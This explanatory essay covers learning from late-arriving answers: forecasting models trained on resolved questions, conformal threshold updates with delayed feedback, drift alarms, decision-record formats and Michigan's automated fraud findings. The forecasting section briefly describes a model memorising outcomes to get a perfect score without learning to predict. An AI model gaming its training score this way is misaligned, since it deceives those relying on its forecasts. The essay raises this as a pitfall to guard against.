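Developers can train a model to forecast public events without a simulation by using questions that have already resolved. They show the model only what was available beforehand and reward it according to the real outcome. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, did this with a medium-sized language model, Qwen3-32B. Its Brier score improved by 27 percent and its calibration error halved. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for instance, events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.) It also outperformed a model from the same family that is seven times as large.

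Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model search for its own evidence while training on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Calibration improved by 30 to 40 percent, and searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the four leading models compared. That gap is too small to count as a lead, but the trained model matched Claude at about 5 percent of the running cost.

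Forecasts of past events can be scored immediately, but the answer may leak to the model. A web page from before the event may have been edited since, or the model may have seen the result in its original training. Afifi and colleagues used several layers of filtering to remove anything published after each question's cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) nevertheless treats forecasting open questions and waiting for them to resolve as the gold standard, because leakage is hard to exclude. It seems sensible to train models on past events and use questions that are still open for the final test.

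Training on outcomes can also make a model overconfident. Suppose seven of ten similar events happened. A model that can't tell them apart does best by answering 0.7 each time, for an average score of 0.21. If it trains on the same ten questions repeatedly, it can memorise which seven happened, answer 1 or 0, and get a perfect score of 0 without learning anything that would help it predict an eleventh event. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns of this drift towards 0 and 100 percent and suggests stopping the training early. Afifi and colleagues used each question only once.

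Training on outcomes may help most with questions on which the crowd is undecided, where Afifi and colleagues' model had its widest margin. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a 10 percent return on simulated Polymarket bets, and 20 percent where market confidence was low, though the total profit was only $52. Interim scores are least useful on these questions, because a price near 0.5 gives little indication of the answer and a model with more information than the crowd looks wrong until the event.

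Developers can train forecasting models only on questions that have resolved, so they cannot yet train them on long-range forecasts. ForecastBench includes some ten-year forecasts, and those made in July 2024 will resolve in July 2034.

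## Correcting an acceptance threshold with late answers

Training a forecaster on resolved questions uses late answers to change the model. An organisation that buys its AI system usually can't change the model, but it can change its acceptance threshold. Online conformal risk control adjusts the threshold automatically whenever an answer arrives, with a mathematical limit on how far the long-run error rate can differ from a chosen target.

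### The update and its bound

Researchers developed the method for AI systems that return a set of possible answers instead of one. Each candidate answer has a score for how badly it fits the model's prediction, and the set contains every candidate that scores at or below the threshold. If the system marks tumours on medical images, the candidates are pixels. With a higher threshold, the system marks more pixels and misses less of the tumour.

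Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, give the update for answers that arrive late:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (sum of L − α over the answers that have just arrived)

L is the loss from an earlier prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the share of the tumour that the marked area missed. The target α is the average loss the user is willing to accept. The step size η determines how far one answer moves the threshold. A loss above the target raises the threshold, which makes later sets larger, and a loss below the target lowers it. If no answer has arrived, the threshold does not change.

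After T predictions, the average loss differs from α by at most

B/(ηT) + (d_max + 1)/T

Scores run from 0 to B, and d_max is the longest possible delay, counted in predictions, not days. The threshold must start within the score range. The loss must be 0 if the set contains every candidate and 1 if it is empty. The bound requires no other assumptions about the data, so it holds even if conditions change or an adversary picks the cases.

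The proof bounds the excess loss by bounding how far the threshold can move. Every answer eventually moves the threshold by η(L − α), so the threshold's total movement, divided by η, equals the total loss in excess of the target. Once the threshold is above B, the set contains everything and new predictions have no loss. After that, only answers still pending can raise it, and there are at most d_max + 1 of them. A similar argument limits how far it can fall below 0. The total movement is therefore at most B + η(d_max + 1), and dividing by ηT gives the bound.

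### An accept-or-hold rule

The same update can set an acceptance threshold, as in this illustration, which Wang and Simeone did not test. An AI system gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. A firm accepts the claim if its confidence is at or above the threshold, and otherwise holds it open. The loss is 1 if the firm accepts a false claim and 0 otherwise. Here a higher threshold means fewer acceptances, so raising it still reduces the loss.

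With a target of 0.05 and a step of 0.02, news that an accepted claim was false raises the threshold by 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. News that it was true lowers the threshold by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. One false claim therefore offsets 19 true ones, so the threshold is stable when 5 percent of claims are false acceptances.

A held claim can't be a false acceptance, so the rule lowers the threshold by 0.001 at once, whether or not the claim was true. The firm can therefore adjust the threshold without learning whether held claims were true, which is the kind of answer a payment company lacks about the payments it blocks. But the firm also can't tell from the rule how many true claims it is holding needlessly.

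The target applies to all claims, not just accepted ones. If the firm accepts half of its claims, one in ten of those it accepts may be false. The firm could leave held claims out of the update, but then a threshold that had risen above 1 would stay there, because the firm would accept nothing and so receive no answers that could lower it.

Only the upper limit on the error rate carries over from prediction sets. An empty prediction set is always wrong, so a threshold that is too low soon corrects itself, but accepting every claim is wrong only when a claim is false. If the AI system is wrong 2 percent of the time, accepting everything gives only 2 percent false acceptances, and no threshold can raise that to 5 percent. The proof limits the threshold's upward and downward movement separately, and the upward limit, which caps false acceptances, still holds.

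A thousand true claims lower the threshold by 1, so without a lower limit it could fall far below 0. If the system then deteriorates, the threshold has to climb back to 0 before the firm holds anything. A floor at 0 prevents this. It also leaves the upper limit intact, because a floor can only raise the threshold.

If answers take at most 50 claims to arrive, the bound after 2,000 claims is 1/(0.02 × 2,000) + 51/2,000, or about 0.05. After 20,000 claims it is about 0.005. With a target of 5 percent, the guarantee is therefore weak at first, allowing up to 10 percent false acceptances, and quite strong later, allowing 5.5 percent. In both cases it allows 1/0.02 + 51 = 101 more errors than the target. A step of 0.1 would reduce that to 61, since the 51 errors due to the delay don't depend on the step size, but each false claim would then raise the threshold by 0.095, a large jump on a scale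 from 0 to 1.

### When conditions suddenly worsen

Suppose the threshold is at 0.6 when the AI system breaks. Every new claim is false but has a confidence of 0.9, and each answer arrives 50 claims later. At first the firm sees only answers about older claims, which leave the threshold roughly where it was, so it accepts 51 false claims before the first correction. It takes sixteen corrections to raise the threshold past 0.9, by which time the firm has accepted 66 false claims.

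In a milder case, where the share of accepted claims that are false rises from 5 to 40 percent, about 20 of the first 51 would be false instead of two or three.

The rule then overshoots. When the firm stops accepting claims, the answers for 50 false claims have not yet arrived, and when they do, they raise the threshold to about 1.8. The threshold falls by only 0.001 per held claim, so the firm has to hold about 850 claims in a row, even if somebody repairs the system in the meantime.

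A smaller step would not avoid this. With a 5 percent target, 66 errors use up the allowance for 1,320 claims, so any rule that brings the average back to the target must be very strict for a long time. If the firm knows what went wrong and has fixed it, resetting the threshold by hand seems reasonable. But the guarantee then starts again, and a firm that resets after every failure could stay well above its target for years.

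### Why the average protects no individual claim

The 66 false acceptances in a row are 0.33 percent of 20,000 claims, so they hardly affect the long-run average. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) therefore also measure how far the error rate is from the target in the worst run of 100 or 250 predictions. In the example, the worst run of 100 claims contains 66 false acceptances.

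Errors can also cluster in one kind of claim. If 4 percent of the claims concern one supplier and the AI system is always wrong about it, the firm could accept all of those claims and still meet the 5 percent target, even though anyone who relied on one would be misled.

A separate threshold for that supplier would help, but there would be far fewer answers to correct it with, because only 800 of the 20,000 claims concern the supplier. If those 800 are evenly spaced, a delay of 50 claims spans only two of them, so the bound is (50 + 3)/800, or about 0.07. The firm could therefore be sure only that false acceptances stay below about 12 percent of the claims about this supplier.

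With prediction sets, a system could even meet the target without looking at the data. If it included every possible answer 95 percent of the time and returned an empty set the other 5 percent, its average loss would be exactly 0.05, but none of its predictions would be useful.

### Following only some of the open claims

So far the firm has learned whether each accepted claim was true. That may take staff who call patients or check answers by hand, and the firm may have too few of them. Wang and Simeone consider a user who can follow at most K open claims at once. If the user stops following a claim before its answer arrives, the user never learns that answer.

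The obvious solution, tracking only the newest K claims, lets the user learn only the answers that arrive within K rounds (a round is one prediction). If most answers take longer, the threshold hardly moves.

Wang and Simeone instead choose at random which claims to follow. If the user knows only the longest possible delay, the best design according to their bound is to select each claim with a fixed probability p, follow the selected claims until their answers arrive, and not follow the others at all. Each answer then counts 1/p times, the same inverse probability weighting that payment companies can use for randomly released payments. A higher p brings in more answers, but it also fills the K places more often, and a claim that arrives when they are full is not followed even if it was selected.

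The weighting makes the threshold change more abruptly. If the firm in the example follows one accepted claim in 20, a followed claim that later proves false raises the threshold by 0.38 instead of 0.019. The firm could use a smaller step, but that would increase the first term of the bound.

The part of the bound that comes from delay shrinks in proportion to d_max/T with unlimited capacity, and in proportion to (d_max/T)^(K/(K+1)) with K places. The table shows the effect for 20,000 claims (T) and a maximum delay of 50 (d_max).

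| Open claims followed at once | Exponent | (50/20,000) to that exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 8/9 | 0.005 |
| All 51 | 1 | 0.0025 |

The figures leave out a constant factor, which is up to 6.4 in Wang and Simeone's bound, so they show the effect of capacity but not the actual guarantee. The first few places matter most, because Wang and Simeone show that a capacity of about ln(T/d_max), which is 6 here, is enough to match the rate for unlimited capacity, apart from a constant. Random selection also weakens the guarantee, because the bound then applies to the expected error rate, averaged over the random draws, whereas with complete follow-up it holds in every run.

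In the tumour experiment, the target was to miss 10 percent of each tumour's area on average over 2,151 images. Answers took 32 rounds on average and never more than 150. Following only the newest claim left the missed share close to 100 percent, because with these delays fewer than one answer in 100,000 arrives in the same round. Following the newest claims reached the target only when at least eight could be followed. Selecting claims at random came close to the target with far fewer claims, and converged faster as the number rose.

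The second experiment used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set, with an average delay of 30 rounds. The loss measured how far the best answer in the set was from a correct one, and the target was 0.3. Following the newest claims failed with four or fewer places and came close to the target only with 16 or more.

Trying to follow too many claims also failed. One random variant, designed without regard to capacity, would have needed about 23 places in the tumour experiment. With four or fewer, it was often full and lost answers it needed. Its marked areas were small only because they missed more of the tumour than the target allowed.

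Wang and Simeone used real images and questions but simulated the delays, so their experiments can't show whether real delays follow the assumed pattern.

### Late answers that are out of date

A delay of 50 claims matters little if the AI system's error rate changes once a year. But if its errors come in bursts of 20, each correction arrives after the burst is over and makes the firm hold good claims.

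El Halabi and Brandt measure this with the delay-to-memory ratio, which is the delay divided by the memory, or how long past errors stay informative. In their simplest case, each forecast error equals the previous one times a number φ, plus random noise, and the memory is −1/ln φ steps. If φ is 0.95, the memory is 19.5 steps, and two errors ten steps apart still have a correlation of 0.60. If φ is 0.6, the memory is about two steps, and the correlation after ten steps is 0.006. An error learned ten steps late is therefore still informative in the first case but almost uninformative in the second.

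They tested the ratio on simulated forecast errors, using a method that widens or narrows a forecast's range as late answers come in. They scored the ranges on how narrow they were and whether they contained the outcome. In the simplest case, results for series with different memories had 79 percent less scatter when compared at the same ratio than at the same delay. The reduction was 46 percent when only the size of the errors was persistent, and between 9 and 27 percent when the errors switched between two regimes. The ratio is therefore a good guide only in the simplest case.

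In the simplest case, it also helps in choosing a step size. When the ratio was well below 1, large steps worked best because the late answers still described current conditions. As the ratio approached 1, the best step size fell sharply. When the errors were independent of one another, the larger steps made the score up to 7 percent worse, however short the delay, because past errors did not help predict later ones.

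El Halabi and Brandt also simulated sudden changes. Longer delays generally made the initial failure worse, but they didn't always slow recovery. After the largest shift in the average error, recovery took 131 steps with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40. One likely reason is that the researchers used larger step sizes for the longest delays. They picked each step size after comparing results across the simulated runs, which a firm facing its first sudden change can't do.

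The method rotates through several error levels instead of using one shared threshold. With a delay of 50, it keeps 50 levels and updates each one with every fiftieth answer. For the same step size, the first term of the bound is nearly 50 times as large as with one shared threshold, so a firm that mainly wants the guarantee would do better with the shared threshold.

### When false claims take longer to come to light

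Suppose that the firm can confirm a true claim at once but discovers a false one only 50 claims later, and that 10 percent of the claims it accepts are false. Over the first 50 claims, the threshold falls by about 0.045 because the firm has seen only confirmations of true claims.

But every answer is eventually counted once, so the bound still holds. It covers any pattern of delays up to the maximum, including one in which false claims always take longest to resolve.

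This correction doesn't cover answers that never arrive. If one in five false acceptances is never discovered, as happens with some missed tumours, and the firm counts those claims as true after a deadline, then a recorded error rate of 5 percent means a real rate of 6.25 percent.

Wang and Simeone's second design for limited capacity uses knowledge of how long answers usually take. It can stop following claims that are unlikely to yield an answer soon, and its bound depends on the average delay instead of the longest. In the experiments, it generally converged faster than the first design and produced smaller sets. But the proof assumes the delays are independent draws from a known distribution.

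This design would give wrong estimates if the delay before an answer depended on whether the claim was true. Suppose the firm stops following claims at an age by which 80 percent of all answers have arrived, but only half of the answers about false claims. If 100 of 1,000 followed claims are false, the firm learns about 50 of them. It counts each answer 1/0.8 = 1.25 times to make up for the missing ones, so it estimates 62.5 false claims instead of 100.

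Wang and Simeone did not test that case, but they tested delays that were correlated over time. The task was image classification with a target loss of 0.02 and four places. When long delays clustered together, the loss under the second design rose to almost twice the target, while the loss under the first stayed close to it. A firm that doesn't know why some answers are late should therefore use the first design, even though its sets are larger.

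Companies that use late answers to compare AI systems face a similar choice of assumptions. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a company that picks the best of several customer-service set-ups. A language model scores every case, and people audit some of them, but the audit results arrive late. The researchers assume that an audit's delay is unrelated to its result, given what the company knows when it requests the audit. They find this plausible because the result exists only once the review is finished. This reason isn't very convincing, since a reviewer who suspects a serious mistake may well take longer.

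Ao and colleagues need the assumption only to limit how much longer the company must wait. Their guarantee of picking the right set-up holds without it, because they widen the margin of error by the most that the pending audits could change the estimate. If 10 audits are pending after 1,000 evaluations of a set-up, and every case had at least a 10 percent chance of an audit, the margin grows by 10/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase is large, but it shrinks as evaluations accumulate. In 60 trials with simulated delays, the method always picked the better of two models, but the choice was easy because one model was right every time and the other only about 7 percent of the time.

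### Raising an alarm

A self-correcting threshold can hide a failure. If the AI system gets much worse, the rule can keep false acceptances near 5 percent by holding almost every claim, and nobody may notice that the system has become useless. The firm also needs an alarm, for which the order in which answers arrive matters.

Dubey and Huo (2026) build such an alarm for question-answering systems in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*. The alarm tracks the fortune of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets before each question that the system errs more often than its permitted rate. If the system keeps to that rate, the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large fortune is evidence that the system is exceeding it. With a permitted rate of 5 percent and a constant stake of 2, an error multiplies the fortune by 1 + 2 × 0.95 = 2.9 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.9. If the alarm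 sounds at $20, the chance that it ever sounds without cause is at most 5 percent, provided the permitted rate is a valid limit.

Suppose customers report errors within a day, but the firm takes a month to confirm that a claim was correct. If it enters the results as they arrive, three early complaints take the fortune to 2.9³, or about $24, and set off the alarm even if the system is working as well as ever. The firm can avoid this by entering results in the order the system made the claims, and waiting for any that are missing. How quickly a result arrives then doesn't affect the bet, but one late result holds up all those behind it.

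Dubey and Huo tested the alarm by replaying a language model's scores on a standard set of exam questions. It sounded within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. Their guarantee covers late answers only while the system stays the same, and it too concerns the average question.

If the firm replaces the model, the answers yet to arrive describe the old one. Dubey and Huo simulated a switch to a weaker model with a target error rate of 10 percent, where an error meant missing the right answer. The error rate was 8.9 percent when they set the threshold using fresh questions answered by the new model, and 15.4 percent when they used the old model's scores.

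## Records that make a later judgment possible

When a firm later learns whether a claim was true, it can use the answer to correct its threshold only if it knows which model made the claim, what score the claim had and what threshold applied on the day of the decision. Organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and result, but often not the step between them. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a format for recording that step.

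The format is for claims that were unsettled when somebody gave them a status. For example, a dataset team may label a product description "medical device" although its annotators split two to one. Later readers tend to take such a status too broadly, reading "accepted" as "true" or assuming that an image released for one web page is cleared for any use.

### Four uses, ten questions and a sample entry

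Brandes works out what a record must contain from what a later reader needs to do with it. Using only the record and the items it cites, the reader should be able to explain why the claim got its status, set limits on what people may rely on that status for, re-derive the decision, and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses, and tests each question by imagining a record that answers only the other nine and asking which use the reader loses. For instance, if the record omits what the status doesn't establish, the reader can't set those limits.

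The table applies the questions to the manufacturer deciding whether to order a cheaper component, in the version where the delay costs $3,000. The details are invented. The last three rows are additions for claims whose truth is not known until later.

| Question | Needed to | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | explain, re-derive, challenge | "Part K-12 meets heat specification 4.2", by inspection model 3.1, with a score of 0.70 |
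| Why was the claim not already settled? | explain, bound | The supplier's test report covers an older version of the part |
| On what material was it decided? | explain, re-derive, challenge | The supplier's report and 40 photographs; no laboratory test yet |
| Who or what decided? | explain, challenge | The purchasing manager, on 2 November |
| Under which rule, applied how? | explain, re-derive, challenge | Final acceptance requires 0.95. Below that, order with a right of return if waiting costs more than the expected cost of reversal. Here $3,000 exceeds 0.3 × $8,000 = $2,400 |
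| What status resulted, and where and how long does it hold? | all four | Accepted provisionally until 30 November; 5,000 parts ordered, for storage only |
| What does the status not establish? | bound | That the part is safe to install |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | bound, challenge | The supplier honours the right of return; specification 4.2 stays in force |
| Can someone re-derive the decision, and what can't they repeat? | re-derive | The cost comparison, yes; the manager's estimate of the $3,000, no |
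| On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | challenge | At the quality department, with evidence that a part has failed |
| What depends on the decision? | | The December production run |
| When will somebody judge it again? | | 16 November, when the laboratory result is due |
| What happens if there is still no answer? | | The firm returns the parts on 27 November |

Brandes asks what the status depends on, but a firm that has to repair a mistake also needs to know which actions rely on it. If the part fails its test, somebody has to find the December production run and stop it. The default date has to fall before the right of return expires on 30 November, because after that the order is no longer provisional.

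Some existing records already contain part of this, such as the Erdős wiki with its warning that "open" is provisional.

### What an automatic check can find

Brandes had already written a machine-readable version of the format in June 2026. To test it, he invented three records (a disputed dataset label, an image release and a change to a clinical-trial registry) and made 164 variants, each with one defect. Schema validation, a standard automatic check of a file's structure, rejected the 51 variants that lacked a required property. It accepted the other 113, in which he had emptied a field, deleted a field needed only in that type of record, or broken a link between fields.

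Brandes chose how many defects of each kind to include, so the 51 out of 164 isn't an estimate of how often validation catches faults in real records. A stronger result is that validation accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions were blank. He added three checks, which caught the remaining defects because he had designed them to. But these checks still accepted the five example records that came with the format, even though those records gave the same vague route of challenge for a label dispute and a software approval.

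The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content, and a public database holds more than 4.7 billion of these statements. The database's form has no field for four of the ten questions: why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it and how to challenge it. Brandes checked 25 statements from 25 platforms to see whether the platforms addressed these questions in the free text. Only 2 platforms addressed any of them. One described a user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, and the other told a host that updating some registration information would lift the restriction.

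Brandes examined only the public entries, so the missing information on how to challenge a decision is less serious than it looks. The law requires platforms to include that information in the notice they send to the affected user.

The form has a field for why the content broke the rule, but in 18 of the 25 statements, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained this. Making a field compulsory does not ensure a useful entry. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another said it had copied the date of its decision into the field for the content's date so that it could upload the statement.

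So far, these tests show that a valid file can be nearly useless, but they don't show that the format works in practice. Brandes, an independent researcher, wrote the format, the test records, the defects and the checks himself. A language model graded the 25 statements and he checked its grades, but no independent person repeated the work. Of those statements, 23 came from one day. He didn't test whether such a record helps readers understand or challenge decisions.

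### Complete records that hide an error

A record can contain answers to all ten questions and still be false. Brandes rewrote the record of the disputed label so that the dissenting vote appeared as agreement and the decision as unanimous. The altered record passed every check and looked adequate to a reader. Someone could discover the falsification only by comparing the altered record with another, such as the annotation software's log.

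*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) classifies claims about what an AI agent did as supported, contradicted or undecidable. A claim can become undecidable if a required record is lost. The paper also shows, as Brandes notes, that a log written only by the party under audit can't establish that nothing was left out. In the sample entry, the software that runs the model should therefore log the score of 0.70, so that the record doesn't depend on the manager alone.

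An accurate log can also preserve a mistake. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a payment that would score 0.85 for fraud risk with correct data. Because some of the data are out of date, it scores 0.62 and passes without review. The log correctly shows what the system received, and the payment looks like any other low-risk one. An investigator would have to compare the logged data with the original source to find the error, and would have no reason to do so until somebody complained.

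Solozobov distinguishes whether a decision can be reconstructed from whether it was right. The first can be answered while the outcome is still unknown. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, he rates the available evidence on whether it is complete, fresh, reliable and representative. He tested this on about 590,000 card payments, simulating delays of 30 to 180 days before anyone learned which were fraudulent. After 60 days, the evidence scored 0.418 even if nothing had changed, and 0.242 if the risk of fraud for the same kinds of payment had changed.

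The monitoring system that Solozobov tested detected every simulated change in which the payments looked different. It missed the changes in which the payments looked the same and only their connection with fraud had changed, as can happen when thieves learn to imitate ordinary customers. No method that uses only payment data can detect such a change, so the company still has to check its records when the disputes arrive. The study doesn't establish how low the score can fall before the company should stop approving payments automatically.

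### Writing the record before the answer arrives

American courts judge a government agency's decision on the reasons it gave when it acted. According to Brandes, a 2020 Supreme Court ruling lets an agency elaborate on those reasons later but not add new ones. A firm faces a similar problem if the purchasing manager explains the order only after the parts have failed, because nobody can then tell an accurate explanation from an excuse. One of Brandes's checks therefore flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, though anyone who can enter a false time can evade it.

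Later information can also distort attempts to reconstruct an earlier decision. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems what they would do at successive points in 96 real admissions to a Chinese cardiology department. In one condition, the systems received test results as they would have become available. In the other, they had the whole stay's results from the start.

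When the systems had the complete record, 90.9 percent of their intermediate decisions already named the final diagnosis, but only 41.9 percent were defensible given what could be known at the time. When they received information step by step, 87.4 percent named the diagnosis and 69.7 percent were defensible. Scoring the systems only on the diagnosis would therefore favor the complete record, even though far more of their decisions were unjustified in that condition.

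When the systems were given the complete record, in about half of their intermediate decisions they explicitly relied on results that did not yet exist. One model, Gemma-3-27B, ordered fewer immediate tests and more treatments at admission than it did when it received the information step by step. A doctor treating the patient at that point would have needed the tests it left out to know whether the treatments were justified.

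The percentages come from a secondary analysis scored by an AI judge, which in the wider study rated about twice as many decisions potentially unsafe as the physicians did. The judge was probably too harsh in both conditions, so the difference between the percentages is better evidence than either one alone. The researchers also had to infer when some of the results became available. They tested AI systems, not people writing up their own past decisions, though people who know an outcome are also prone to hindsight bias.

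### A wrong claim and an unreasonable decision

The AI judge had access to each patient's final diagnosis, so Chen and colleagues gave it rules against using hindsight. It had to assess each decision on the evidence available at the time and accept any defensible alternative. It could not penalise a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it. It could rate potential harm as moderate or severe only if there was a credible way the decision could have harmed that patient.

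The same approach works for the manufacturer. If the laboratory finds that part K-12 fails, the firm should count the claim as false when it adjusts its threshold. But the order was still reasonable, because the manager knew the probability was only 0.70 and had secured a right of return. A firm that reviews only false claims will miss unreasonable decisions that turn out well, such as the clerk's decision to open a doubtful attachment that happened to be safe.

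Such cases may be common. Chen and colleagues also had physicians rate a sample of the step-by-step decisions. They estimate that in the Chinese admissions, 55.2 percent of the AI systems' acceptable final diagnoses came after at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most common fault was failing to recommend something urgent.

A good record can also expose an unreasonable decision. In another of Brandes's invented cases, a rule applies only to changes made after a clinical trial begins enrolling patients, but the system applies it to an earlier change. The record lists both dates correctly and passes the automatic checks, but a reader who compares the dates will see that the rule didn't apply.

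To judge a decision later, a reader needs a record of what information was missing as well as what the decision-maker saw. The sample entry includes a note that there was no laboratory test yet. Without that note, a later reader might not know whether the test didn't exist or the manager had ignored it. A decision-maker can also have had access to information they didn't read.

Experts given the same evidence may still disagree about what was reasonable. In a pilot by Chen and colleagues, ten people with clinical backgrounds rated 50 decisions that the AI judge had flagged as errors. Their agreement was 0.16 on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In the main study, senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. A firm that plans to review old decisions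 should decide in advance who will judge them and by what standard.

### Storage, privacy and records written to look good

Writing the records takes far more work than storing them. A payment company that keeps two kilobytes on each of a million payments needs two gigabytes of storage, but if an employee spends two minutes writing a reason for each payment, the writing takes more than 33,000 hours.

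Many false claims looked settled when they were accepted, so they would get only an ordinary log entry under Brandes's proposal to limit full records to unsettled claims. Solozobov gives the example of a payment that scores 0.72, just below the review threshold of 0.75, and passes automatically. If it proves fraudulent, an investigator needs to know the score, the threshold and why the company chose that threshold. Software can log the score and threshold for every payment, and the company has to write down its reason only once. Staff can then limit longer entries to claims they hold open, decisions that override the software, and a small random sample of the rest. A firm that can follow up only some of its open claims should still log the others, since it may still learn whether they were true.

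Privacy is harder to protect, because the evidence often concerns people who did not choose to be in the record. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues warn in *Accountability Capture* (2025) that records kept to hold organisations accountable can themselves become a form of surveillance. The EU addresses this in content moderation by giving the affected user a full statement and the public a shorter one without personal data. Deleting evidence early also protects privacy, but if a hospital deletes a mammogram before an interval cancer could appear, nobody can judge the reading again. The deletion date should therefore come after the review date, with enough time left for a challenge.

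Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping. Brandes reports that most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was good. But some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events in a more favourable category, or falsified entries. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

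A longer form gives such people more to falsify, so organisations need to compare a sample of entries with logs that the decision-makers can't edit. They can also make falsification less tempting by not punishing reasonable decisions that turn out badly. If the purchasing manager expects to be blamed whenever a part fails, he has a reason to change the 0.70 to 0.96 afterwards, and nobody may notice unless the model's log still contains the original score.

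## Michigan's automated fraud findings, reopened in bulk

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had to reopen more than 60,000 fraud accusations generated by its computer system from October 2013 to August 2015. The agency had treated each accusation as final unless the person appealed in time. A firm with good records can reopen one bad decision in an afternoon, but reviewing these accusations took the agency another two years, and the main lawsuit over them lasted seven years.

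The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) applied rules that people had written and was not a learning model, although Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) call it a model in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. Its fraud findings are still comparable to AI claims, because the agency acted on them by taking people's money before finding out whether they were true. A faulty rule also produces the same mistake in every case it covers, much as a model with a systematic error does.

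### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

Claimants report their earnings weekly, but employers often reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency averaged those wages over the quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Her $7,800 in wages averages $600 a week over 13 weeks. She appears to have hidden $600 of earnings in each week she was out of work, although she and her employer both reported correctly.

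The agency also sent claimants questionnaires. The plaintiffs in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022) said the questionnaires didn't explain what the agency suspected and went only to claimants' online accounts, without a letter or e-mail announcing them. Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home* adds that the messages often arrived six months or more after the person had gone back to work, and that people who didn't respond were automatically found guilty of fraud. Both accounts come from the agency's opponents, the second from a union federation. But a state audit also concluded that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

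A missing reply is evidence of fraud only if guilty people are more likely than innocent ones to leave the question unanswered, and they aren't if neither group sees the question.

The penalty was twice the overpayment if the overpayment was below $500, and four times otherwise. If the woman in the example had received $300 a week in benefits, she would owe $2,100 in repayment and an $8,400 penalty, or $10,500 in all, plus interest of 1 percent a month. The agency could collect by garnishing wages and intercepting tax refunds. The union federation says most people learned of the accusation only when the agency began collecting in these ways.

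In the earlier cases, the truth wasn't known at first because a cancer had not yet grown or a cardholder had not yet complained. In Michigan, the information needed to check a fraud finding often existed from the start, in the employer's weekly payroll records. The agency hadn't obtained those records, and later found that employers were often reluctant to provide them.

In August 2015 the agency stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone, and staff began reviewing each potential finding first. The Michigan Legislature's *Unemployment Insurance Amendments* (2016) reports that the review added only four or five days to a case and had not substantially increased the need for staff or money.

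### Which cases the 93 percent describes

In the agency's first large review of MiDAS, staff checked 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. They overturned 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, and upheld 1,462, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Journalists often say that MiDAS was wrong 93 percent of the time, but that rate covers only the reviewed findings, not all 53,633 cases that the system had flagged. The headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) applies it to the state's fraud findings in general.

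The table compares that review with later ones. The final counts come from *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), published by the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, the unemployment agency's parent body. They include cases from the earlier reviews, so the rows overlap.

| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
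| Computer with some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator, final count | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together, final count | 62,784 | 70% |

The final counts cover only cases in which the accused person had not appealed. In 64 percent of these, the computer made the finding without a person. The better estimate of how often these automated findings failed is 85 percent, because it covers all of them. If all the cases in the first review were among them, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the rest.

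Findings that an investigator had handled were also often reversed. In the cases with staff involvement that the agency had reviewed by May 2017, 72 percent of the reversals involved averaging wages, a method the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Investigators who start from the averaged figure are likely to confirm the computer's mistake. The gap between 85 and 44 percent doesn't measure how much investigators helped, since the cases they received may have been different.

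A fraud finding combines two claims, that somebody received too much and that they did so on purpose, so a reversal doesn't prove that the person was entitled to the money. The agency said in August 2017 that in most reversals people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but without intent to defraud. This is hard to reconcile with its figures from May, because averaged wages don't show that anyone was overpaid. The two statements cover different sets of cases, which may explain part of the difference, but the agency also had a reason to prefer the milder account.

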